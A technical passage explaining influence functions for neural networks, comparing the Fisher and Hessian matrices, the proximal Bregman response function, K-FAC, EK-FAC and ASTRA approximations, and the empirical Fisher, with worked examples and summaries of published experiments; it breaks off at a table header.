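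The assumptions limit what the bound can tell us about neural networks. If the outputs are linear in the parameters, $C_2$ is zero and $F=H$, so the choice of matrix doesn't matter. If they are not linear, the loss is usually not convex and the bound doesn't apply. For that case, Lev and Wilson compare the two estimates with each other, using enough damping to make both matrices positive definite. The difference follows from a short identity:

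$$(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}R\,(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m .$$

The estimates are therefore close if $R$ is small compared with the damped curvature.

Multiplying a vector by $F$ also takes less computation than multiplying it by $H$, because $F$ needs only first derivatives of the network. By Lev and Wilson's count, the product with $F$ takes about as many operations as three evaluations of the model, while the product with $H$ takes about as many as four.

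Their experiments used LiSSA for both matrices. In one, they trained two-layer networks to predict income, crime rates and medical expenses, then removed the influence of training examples that made the predictions depend more on sex or race. Using either matrix improved fairness by a similar amount with little loss of accuracy, and $F$ was faster. With a different scaling factor in LiSSA, using $H$ no longer improved fairness reliably.

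In another experiment, Lev and Wilson estimated test loss by cross-validation, leaving out 6,000 training examples at a time. The estimates with $F$ followed the trend of the true test loss and took about half as long. The estimates with $H$ were useless, and a smaller scaling factor did not fix them. However, they had chosen a network with 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay so that $H$ would be badly conditioned. The result shows that LiSSA is more robust with $F$, but it does not show how well $H$ would have worked with enough damping.

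The data attribution experiment used two convolutional networks that distinguish planes from cars. The most influential images were the same with both matrices, and no image's score differed between the two by more than 20% of the largest score. The experiment didn't include retraining the networks without these images, so the agreement is evidence that $F$ approximates $H$, but not that either matrix gives accurate influence scores.

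### A question for which F is exact

Bae and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They observed that when training has stopped early, retraining without an example mostly shows the effect of training for longer. To isolate the effect of the example, they replaced the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters $\theta^s$ already minimise, converged or not. The solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

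$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_iD_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i^s\big)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u_i(\theta)$ are the network's outputs on training example $i$ and $u_i^s$ are its outputs at $\theta^s$. The middle term is the change in weight, with $\epsilon=-1/N$ for removal. The last term, the proximity term, penalises moving the parameters. The first penalises changing the predictions, and it uses the Bregman divergence

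$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs. The divergence is the height of the loss above its tangent at the present outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, this height is never negative, and it is zero at $u=u^s$.

For squared error, the divergence is $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$. For softmax with cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. Neither depends on the label. Bae and colleagues point out that minimising the divergence term is equivalent to training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as soft labels. $F$ averages over labels drawn from the model, so it is the Hessian of this soft-label training loss at $\theta^s$.

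The chain rule gives the same result without mentioning labels. The gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the parameters is

$$J_i(\theta)^\top\left[\nabla\ell_i(u_i(\theta))-\nabla\ell_i(u_i^s)\right].$$

The bracket is zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is a stationary point however early training stopped. The second derivative has two parts. The first comes from differentiating the bracket and equals $J_i^\top A_iJ_i$, whose average is $G$. The second comes from differentiating $J_i$ and multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the bracket, so it is zero at $\theta^s$. The ordinary training loss does not subtract the tangent, so its bracket would contain only the output error $\nabla\ell_i(u_i(\theta))$, and the second part would be $R$.

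The proximity term adds $\lambda I$ to the curvature. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero for every small $\epsilon$ and differentiating at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$(G+\lambda I)\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+g_m=0,\qquad\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m .$$

The derivation does not involve $H$. It also needs neither convergence nor a convex training loss, because $G+\lambda I$ is positive definite for any $\lambda>0$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the formula with damped $G$ as the exact influence for a different object rather than an approximation.

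We can check this on the exponential model with labels 0 and 1.5, where $F=5$ and $H=4$. The table shows the change in $\theta$ when we reduce the second example's weight, with no damping.

| Weight lowered by | Retraining | PBRF | Predicted with $F$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.00253 | −0.00202 | −0.00200 |
| 50% | −0.347 | −0.180 | −0.100 |

For the small change, the estimate using $F$ is off by a fifth for retraining but within 1% for the PBRF. For the large change, it is far off for both because it is still a first-order estimate.

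### Five gaps between an influence estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to find out why influence estimates disagree with retraining. They moved from one to the other in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs on the training data:

- **Warm start:** begin retraining from $\theta^s$ instead of from the original random parameters.
- **Proximity:** add the penalty for moving away from $\theta^s$, which corresponds to damping.
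- **Non-convergence:** replace the training loss with the Bregman term, which gives the PBRF.
- **Linearisation:** replace the network and the loss with their local approximations, which gives the formula with damped $G$.
- **Solver:** replace the exact inverse with the output of LiSSA.

They repeated this for 20 randomly chosen deletions per network. The table gives average distances between outputs, which are comparable only within a row.

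| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
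| VGG13, MNIST | 7.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In most of the networks, the first three gaps are far larger than the last two. The transformer was trained for only ten passes over the data because it overfitted. It has the largest non-convergence gap and the only sizeable linearisation error.

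A better approximation to $G$, or a better solver, can reduce only the solver error. The warm-start gap comes from the starting point, so no choice of matrix can reduce it. Less damping would shrink the proximity gap, but Bae and colleagues found that it increases the linearisation and solver errors.

The non-convergence gap comes partly from $R$, which the PBRF leaves out and $H$ would restore, and partly from the unfinished training that Koh and Liang allowed for with their parabola. Unfinished training moves the parameters even when no example is removed. This drift doesn't shrink as the data set grows, but the effect of one example does, so the drift can easily dominate the measured distance without changing the ranking. The table therefore shows how far the outputs move at each step, but not how much each step harms the ranking.

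Bae and colleagues also varied the conditions for a network trained on a tenth of MNIST. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, greater width reduced the linearisation error, and stronger weight decay reduced all five gaps. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues reported. Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error.

They then compared predicted changes in test loss with actual changes for five networks on MNIST. The predictions had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. With only 20 deletions per network, differences within either range mean little, but the difference between the ranges is clear.

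In a further test on four smaller networks, they also computed the estimates with $H$. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.91 to 0.94 with $G$ and 0.71 to 0.88 with $H$. We would expect this from the derivation, since $G$ is the curvature of the PBRF objective. Neither set of estimates consistently predicted the results of retraining from scratch.

### The dispute over the target

The high correlations with the PBRF are weaker evidence for influence functions than they seem. Damped $G$ gives the derivative of the PBRF, so the comparison tests only whether the response is close to linear and whether the solver is accurate, not whether the PBRF is worth knowing.

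Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is the more useful quantity because it removes the effect of extra training, which someone asking how an example affected a model doesn't want mixed into the answer. They supported this with a test that doesn't use the Bregman term. Starting from $\theta^s$, they continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. Across the four smaller networks, influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary retraining from $\theta^s$. They computed these estimates with $H$, so the test supports their explanation of what goes wrong with retraining, but not the choice of $G$.

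*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar target for people who have only the finished model, which is to train that model further, with suitable adjustment and averaging. The paper tests several gradient-based methods against this target on tabular, image and text data. First-order methods, which use no curvature, sometimes approximated it well but got worse as the further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but "surprisingly lower in quality". A method that agrees well with the PBRF therefore may not agree well with another target that also starts from the finished model.

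Other uses of influence functions aim to predict the effect of actual retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep retraining as the target in the distributional approach of the previous section, and their limit contains $H$. In a separate paper, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues apply influence functions to image generators, partly because of concern about how much individual copyright owners' works contribute to the output. They ask what a model would produce without certain images in its training data. They use $G$ with damping, but justify it as an approximation to $H$ and judge the scores by retraining. For a question like theirs, the PBRF derivation does not justify the scores if they fail to predict what retraining does.

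The PBRF has nevertheless become a standard reference. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a "classical approach" to defining influence without unrealistic assumptions. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) use it instead of retraining to evaluate influence estimates for groups of examples. They account for the curvature lost when the group is removed, which the usual sum of individual estimates ignores, and adjust the weights of clusters within the group. Their estimates predict the PBRF better than the sum does. Because the PBRF is well defined and they could compute it once per group, they could measure an improvement that noise in retraining might have hidden. This comparison doesn't show whether their correction also helps predict the effect of retraining.

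The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding the examples that matter most to the current model, such as candidates for relabelling. It is a poor substitute for retraining when the question is what a model would have done without the data.

### Damping and the flat directions

A second criticism is that the PBRF includes an arbitrary number, $\lambda$, which may decide the result wherever the curvature is low. For exactly flat directions of $G$ this isn't a problem. Moving a little along such a direction leaves the predictions on all training examples unchanged to first order, so it leaves their losses unchanged too. No training gradient has a component along that direction, and it contributes nothing to the score whatever the damping. (With $H$, the theorem in the previous section had to assume this.)

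In nearly flat directions, by contrast, the damping sets the weight and the curvature hardly matters. Bae and colleagues used a damping of 0.001 for most networks and 0.01 for the transformer. With $\lambda=0.001$, a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$ gets a factor of 999 in the score, instead of the million it would get without damping.

One reply is that real training is also limited. Bae and colleagues note that stopping early has a similar effect to a proximity penalty. We can check this against the previous section's table of resumed training, where the shifts at $t=10$ were 0.10, 6.3 and 10 for curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0. With $\lambda=1/t=0.1$, the damped formula gives 0.099, 5 and 10. Damping can therefore represent a specific amount of further training, which makes it less arbitrary.

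But someone still has to choose the damping $\lambda$, and comparing estimates with the PBRF can't help, because changing $\lambda$ changes both the estimate and the PBRF. Different damping can also make one solver look more accurate than another. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients, and Bae and colleagues traced this to software that used different damping for the two methods.

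### Labels drawn from a wrong model

In the score $g_q^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m$, only $F$ replaces the actual labels with the model's own. The gradients $g_q$ and $g_m$ still use the actual labels, so they still reflect the mistakes that make an example influential.

Consider a classifier with a single logit $u$ and one parameter. If it gives an example's label a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient has size $0.01\,|u'|$. If it gives the label a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size $0.99\,|u'|$. When $u'$ is the same for both examples, each contributes $0.0099\,u'^2$ to $F$, but the badly fitted one gets a score 99 times as large.

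Scores computed with $F$ work well for finding labeling errors. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and the PBRF and its influence estimate performed similarly.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had the opposite complaint, that influence functions return too many outliers. They wrote the score with $F$ for likelihood losses and approximated its inverse for larger networks. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. To get more typical examples, they divided each score by a measure of the training example's overall effect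 on the model. The number of different images rose to 26,430 and the average probability to 0.928.

$F$ leaves out the effect of the errors on the curvature. In the badly fitted exponential model with labels −5 and 4, $H=-1$ and $F=5$. If the second example loses 1% of its weight, the formula with $F$ predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 0.012, which matches the PBRF. Resumed training, however, has no minimum to reach in that direction.

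## Inverting the Fisher matrix layer by layer

$F$ has as many entries as $H$, so for a large network it is also too big to invert directly. But $F$ is an average of gradient outer products, and within one layer those gradients have a simple form. Researchers use this form to approximate $F$ with matrices small enough to invert directly.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the approximation, known as K-FAC, to speed up training. An optimiser has to update the inverse repeatedly because the parameters keep changing, but influence functions need only one inverse because the model is already trained.

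### Two small matrices per layer

A layer receives a list of numbers $a$, its input activations, from the layer below and multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ to get its outputs $s=Wa$. Let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The slope of the loss for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is then $b_ja_i$, a product of one number from each list. K-FAC builds on this as follows:

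1. Ignore the curvature between layers. This leaves one block of $F$ per layer, and each block has its own inverse.
2. Write each entry of a block as an average. For the weights from input $i$ to output $j$ and from input $k$ to output $l$, the entry is $\mathbb E[a_ia_k\,b_jb_l]$.
3. Assume that products of activations are independent of products of output gradients, so that the entry becomes $\mathbb E[a_ia_k]\,\mathbb E[b_jb_l]$. These averages are entries of two small matrices, $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$ and $B=\mathbb E[bb^\top]$.
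4. Invert $A$ and $B$. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the inverse-curvature-vector product for the layer is $B^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

After step 3, the block is the Kronecker product $A\otimes B$, which consists of every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $B$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block of $F$ has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and would take more than a petabyte to store. $A$ and $B$ together have about $3.4\times10^7$ entries and fit in 134 megabytes. Inverting the full block would take on the order of $5\times10^{21}$ operations, compared with about $10^{11}$ for inverting $A$ and $B$.

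Unlike the activations, the output gradients depend on the labels. For each input, Martens and Grosse draw a label from the model's predictions and run the backward pass as if that label were the target. Because the labels are sampled this way, the result approximates $F$. With the actual labels, the same four steps would approximate the empirical Fisher. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) distinguishes several variants of K-FAC that correspond to different curvature matrices, so the name alone doesn't identify which matrix someone has inverted.

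In a language model, the sampled token serves only as a label. After "The capital of France is", the procedure might draw "Lyon" as the label, but the next position still receives "Paris" as its input. Grosse and colleagues admit that this looks odd but explain that it is the correct way to approximate $G$. Most implementations draw only one label per input, which adds some sampling error.

A similar shortcut exists for $H$, but it offers little benefit. For a single example, the within-layer block of $H$ is the Kronecker product of $aa^\top$ and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Computing those second derivatives takes more than an ordinary backward pass, and with smooth activation functions they can reintroduce negative eigenvalues. In ReLU networks, the within-layer blocks of $H$ and $F$ are equal anyway.

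Martens and Grosse call the independence assumption in step 3 "a major approximation" and don't expect it to become exact under realistic conditions. They show that the approximation error depends on statistics that are zero when the activations and output gradients jointly follow a normal distribution. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure of $F$.

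### Correcting the eigenvalues

A small layer shows how the independence assumption can fail. Suppose it has two inputs and two outputs. Half of the examples have activations $(2,0)$ and output gradients $\pm(2,0)$, while the other half have activations $(0,1)$ and output gradients $\pm(0,1)$, with the signs depending on the sampled label. Input 1 is therefore active only when output 1 matters, and input 2 only when output 2 matters. The block of $F$ is diagonal, with these entries:

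| Weight | Exact $F$ | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 to output 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

K-FAC halves the curvature of the two weights that matter and assigns curvature to two weights that have none. The last column comes from eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*.

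The correction uses the fact that the eigenvectors of $A\otimes B$ are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$. K-FAC gives each one an eigenvalue that is the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $B$. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues directly:

$$\Lambda_k=\mathbb E\!\left[(q_k^\top g)^2\right].$$

Here $q_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvector of the layer's K-FAC block and $g$ is the layer's gradient with a sampled label. The average squared component of the gradient along $q_k$ is the exact curvature of $F$ in that direction. Storing the $\Lambda_k$ values for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer adds another 16.8 million numbers, which brings the total to three times the number of weights. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to every $\Lambda_k$.

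George and colleagues prove that, for the given eigenvectors, these eigenvalues minimize the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix, so EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by this measure. They also warn that a better approximation to the matrix doesn't guarantee a better inverse. For example, overstating an eigenvalue of 0.01 by 0.09 barely changes the squared error, but it shrinks that direction's contribution to an influence score tenfold.

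EK-FAC can't correct errors in K-FAC's eigenvectors. Suppose the activations in the small layer are $(2,\sigma)$ and the output gradients are $\pm(2,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. $A$ and $B$ are then both diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, and K-FAC assigns the four weights curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1. These are the correct diagonal entries of $F$, so EK-FAC leaves them unchanged. But the exact $F$ also has entries of 4 that link the first weight to the fourth and the second to the third, and both approximations set these to zero.

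The effect on a score can be large. For a training gradient of $(4,2,2,1)$ and a query gradient that involves only the fourth weight, EK-FAC without damping gives a score of 1. The exact score, using the pseudoinverse, is 1/17, or about 0.06.

George and colleagues tested EK-FAC as an optimiser and used the actual labels, so their experiments approximated the empirical Fisher. Their mathematics also applies to $F$, but their experiments do not show how well EK-FAC approximates $F$ or how accurate the resulting influence scores are.

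### One fit for all queries

Fitting EK-FAC takes backward passes over the training data to estimate $A$, $B$ and the eigenvalues, plus an eigendecomposition of each small matrix. This is done only once, because none of it depends on the query. Each new query then requires only a few multiplications by the small matrices. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, these take about $2.7\times10^{11}$ scalar multiplications, roughly as many as the layer needs to compute gradients for ten passages of 512 tokens. LiSSA has no fitting step, but it repeats its full computation for every query.

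The choice between them therefore depends on the number of queries. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports timings for a small language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. Fitting EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, and each pairwise computation then took 3.6 seconds. A competing method, which uses only the dominant eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as long per pair, so computing about ten pairs with it would take as long as fitting EK-FAC.

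### From small networks to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, though they had to adapt the method and leave out some parts of the model. The largest models anyone had applied influence functions to before then were image transformers with 300 million parameters.

They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed, and acknowledged that this probably misses some patterns of influence. In the experiment with 1.6 million parameters, leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

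A second difficulty is that K-FAC is designed for layers whose gradient is a single product of activations and output gradients. In a language model, every token in a passage passes through the same weights, so the gradient for a 512-token passage is a sum of 512 such products. The block of $F$ would be 512 times the single-token block if the tokens' contributions were independent, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect this factor to vary by direction, and to be closer to 512 for grammatical roles and closer to $512^2$ for the topic of a passage.

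Rescaling the whole block therefore wouldn't help. They estimated $A$ and $B$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues $\Lambda_k$ with gradients summed over the whole passage. This makes the curvature along each eigenvector right on average, but the eigenvectors still rely on the independence assumption. For the largest models, they also divided each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory. They set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

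Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) on small networks for regression and image classification and on a language model with 810 million parameters. For each query, they calculated the correlation between the influence scores of 500 training examples and the PBRF. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on every task, and both did better than the plain dot product of gradients. Over ten queries, EK-FAC took far less time than LiSSA, even counting the time needed to fit EK-FAC.

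This comparison supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC's inverse is accurate, because LiSSA is itself inaccurate when it stops before the flat directions have converged. Grosse and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the model with 52 billion parameters, and they didn't compare EK-FAC with retraining for a model of any size. They say they don't address how well the PBRF captures the training effects they want to understand.

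Once the inverse was tractable, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses the abstract connections they hoped to find.

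They instead processed many queries together. After multiplying each query gradient by the inverse, they compressed the result to a matrix of rank 32, which hardly changed the scores. Hundreds of compressed queries then fit in memory, so they had to compute each training gradient only once for all of them. They searched at least ten million passages this way.

### Using EK-FAC to start an iterative solve

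EK-FAC's errors don't shrink with more computation, because they come from its assumptions. LiSSA's do shrink, but slowly along flat directions. Wang and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeatedly corrects it:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[g_q-(\hat G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k\right].$$

$P$ is the EK-FAC approximation, $\hat G_k$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random batch, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket measures how far $u_k$ is from solving the equation. LiSSA would add a multiple of this error directly, while ASTRA first multiplies it by EK-FAC's inverse. This step, called preconditioning, enlarges the corrections along flat directions, where LiSSA barely moves.

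In the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, LiSSA needed about 460 steps to come within 1% of the solution along the flat direction. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 8 and 0.2, so its estimate for the flat direction is twice the true value. With $\alpha=1$ and no damping or sampling noise, each ASTRA step then halves the remaining error in that direction, and six steps from EK-FAC's answer bring the error below 1%. The preconditioner only has to be roughly right because it changes the speed of the solve without changing the solution it approaches.

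That solution is the inverse of damped $G$, computed without assuming that layers are independent of each other or that activations are independent of output gradients. ASTRA therefore estimates the influence score for $F$ more accurately, but it still omits the residual term by which $F$ differs from $H$.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression and image networks and on a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They gave ASTRA and EK-FAC the same damping and compared their linear datamodeling scores (LDS). ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many of them, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the scores from models trained with different random seeds.

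The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so K-FAC must also assume that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position. ASTRA removes the errors that these assumptions cause.

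In some cases, such as a network trained on images of clothing, a better inverse helped much more after averaging over several models. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main limit on the scores in these cases. An accurate inverse can't remove that randomness because it describes only one trained model.

The drawback is that some of the work again depends on the query. The table compares the three methods but omits the training gradients, which all three need.

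| Method | Work once per model | Work for each query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiSSA | None | Often thousands of steps |
| EK-FAC | Fit the small matrices and eigenvalues | A few matrix multiplications |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | EK-FAC's multiplications, then 200 to 300 steps |

For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues ran 300 steps with 16 passages each, or 4,800 passages per query. If similar settings worked for a much larger model, these steps would add little computation to a search through ten million passages, but they would add much more, relative to the rest of the work, when examining only a few training examples chosen in advance. GPT-2 is the largest model they tested, so it is unclear whether a few hundred steps would be enough at 52 billion parameters.

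### Testing the independence of layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC discard all curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev used their method for computing products with $H$ to test whether this curvature is small. They drew a random vector $v$ and computed $Hv$. They then set every component of $v$ outside one transformer layer to zero, multiplied the new vector by $H$, and compared the two products within that layer. If there were no curvature between layers, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine similarity would be 1.

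For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. A cosine of 0.31 means that the layer's own block accounted for about a tenth of the squared length of the product. If all the entries of $H$ were about the same size, that share would be about 1/28, or 4%. Curvature is therefore somewhat concentrated within layers, but most of the product came from curvature between layers. K-FAC discards even more than this test did, because it also ignores curvature between different weight matrices in the same transformer layer.

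They repeated the test on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model that they had fine-tuned on programming problems. The relative error was 1.21 and the average cosine 0.004, although the last layer did noticeably better. Granziol and Juarev read this as strong coupling between layers, but the two numbers are hard to reconcile. The contributions from inside and outside the layer come from independent random components, so in a model this large they should be nearly perpendicular. The squared relative error and the squared cosine should then add up to about 1. The sum is 0.98 for Qwen but 1.47 for the coding model.

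Numerical noise would explain the excess, because independent rounding errors in the two products would push the cosine towards zero and the relative error above 1. The absolute differences in this test were also nearly twenty times smaller than for Qwen, so rounding errors could affect this result more, and the Qwen result is more reliable.

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations can "fail catastrophically", and name influence functions among the affected applications. Their measurements don't show that EK-FAC fails this way, partly because they tested $H$ rather than $F$. In ReLU networks the residual term is nonzero only in entries that link different weight matrices, so $H$ and $F$ can differ most in the entries this test examines. In the two-weight network from earlier, the entry linking the layers is 1.5 in $H$ and 1 in $F$.

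But $F$ isn't block-diagonal either. In the same two-weight network, discarding the entry of 1 doubles every influence score. Martens and Grosse also found substantial curvature between layers in their small network. They reported that the block-diagonal version approximated K-FAC's estimate of the whole matrix rather poorly, but that its inverse approximated the inverse of that estimate reasonably well.

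They explain this with a result about linear regression. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scale, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. $F$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients under sampled labels. The gradients of other weights in the same layer are probably the most useful for predicting the gradient of one weight, and once those are known, other layers add little. So the entries of the inverse that link different layers can be small even when the corresponding entries of $F$ are large.

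For example, suppose two layers have 50 weights each, and $F$ has 1 in every diagonal entry and 0.5 everywhere else. If we drop the entries between the layers, the relative error for a random vector $v$ is about 0.7 in $Fv$ but only about 0.1 in $F^{-1}v$. The dropped entries matter mostly along the direction in which all the weights increase together. The curvature in that direction is 50.5, so it contributes most of $Fv$ but very little of $F^{-1}v$.

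The opposite can also happen. With one weight in each layer and an entry of 0.99 between them, dropping that entry again causes an error of about 0.7 in products with the matrix. But it also raises the curvature along $(1,-1)$ from 0.01 to 1, which makes that direction's contribution to an influence score a hundred times too small. A large error in products with the matrix is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the inverse is, and random vectors may also behave differently from the gradients of real queries.

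ASTRA's results are more relevant, because its solve includes the curvature between layers and Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the scores themselves. Its advantage over EK-FAC shows that EK-FAC's approximations together make the scores less accurate. ASTRA also corrects the errors within layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the inaccuracy comes from treating layers as independent.

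## The empirical Fisher as a cheap substitute

EK-FAC makes $F$ manageable by assuming that each layer has a simple structure. The empirical Fisher, $\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_ig_ig_i^\top$, is a simpler alternative that doesn't need this assumption. It uses the training gradients at the actual labels, which influence scores require anyway. Like $F$, it is an average of outer products, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which it has curvature, is at most $N$, which makes it easy to invert once damping is added.

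To see why, put the gradients of $m$ examples side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Gamma$, so that $\tilde F=\frac1m\Gamma\Gamma^\top$. The Woodbury identity then gives

$$(\tilde F+\lambda I)^{-1}v=\frac1\lambda\left[v-\Gamma\left(m\lambda I+\Gamma^\top\Gamma\right)^{-1}\Gamma^\top v\right].$$

The matrix $\Gamma^\top\Gamma$ contains the dot products between the gradients. It has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, however many parameters the model has.

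Take a model with three parameters, two training gradients $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, damping of 0.5 and the query gradient $v=(1,1,1)$. The small matrix is

$$m\lambda I+\Gamma^\top\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and $\Gamma^\top v=(2,2)$. Solving the two equations gives $(0.5,0.5)$, so we subtract half of each gradient from $v$, which leaves $(0.5,0,0.5)$, and divide by 0.5. The answer is $(1,0,1)$, and multiplying it by $\tilde F+0.5I$ does return $(1,1,1)$. The direction $(1,-1,1)$ is perpendicular to both gradients, so the identity only divides it by $\lambda$. Along every such direction, the influence score is a rescaled dot product.

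Damping is essential here. Suppose the model has more parameters than training examples and the $N$ training gradients are linearly independent. The pseudoinverse of $\tilde F$ then gives every training example a score of $N$ on itself and 0 on every other training example, whatever the data are. (At a stationary point the gradients add up to zero. If they are otherwise independent, the scores are $N-1$ and $-1$.)

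Most of these advantages don't depend on using the actual labels. If we draw one label per input from the model, the average of the gradient outer products also has low rank and no negative eigenvalues, and the Woodbury identity still applies. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this average is an unbiased estimate of $F$ and takes no more computation than $\tilde F$. For influence functions, though, $\tilde F$ saves only one backward pass per example, by reusing the gradients with actual labels that the scores already require.

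### Errors in place of curvature

Kunstner and colleagues argue that $\tilde F$ does not in general capture curvature. With squared error, the loss gradient of example $i$ is its output error $r_i$ times the gradient of its output $u_i$, so

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_ir_i^2\,\nabla u_i\nabla u_i^\top,\qquad F=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla u_i\nabla u_i^\top .$$

$\tilde F$ weights each example by the square of its error, which doesn't appear in $F$. An example with an error of 10 contributes as much to $\tilde F$ as 10,000 examples with errors of 0.1 and the same output gradient. An example that the model fits perfectly contributes nothing, even if it strongly constrains the parameters.

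This can reverse a ranking even in linear regression, where $H=F$. Let the prediction be $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. Two examples have the input $(1,0)$ and labels of 0.1 and −0.1, and two have the input $(0,1)$ and labels of 2 and −2. The best fit is $\theta=(0,0)$, where $H$ has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and $\tilde F$ has 0.005 and 2. For a query gradient of $(1,1)$, the two examples with negative labels compare as follows:

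| Label | Output error | Score with $H$ | Score with $\tilde F$ | Parameter shift after refitting without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
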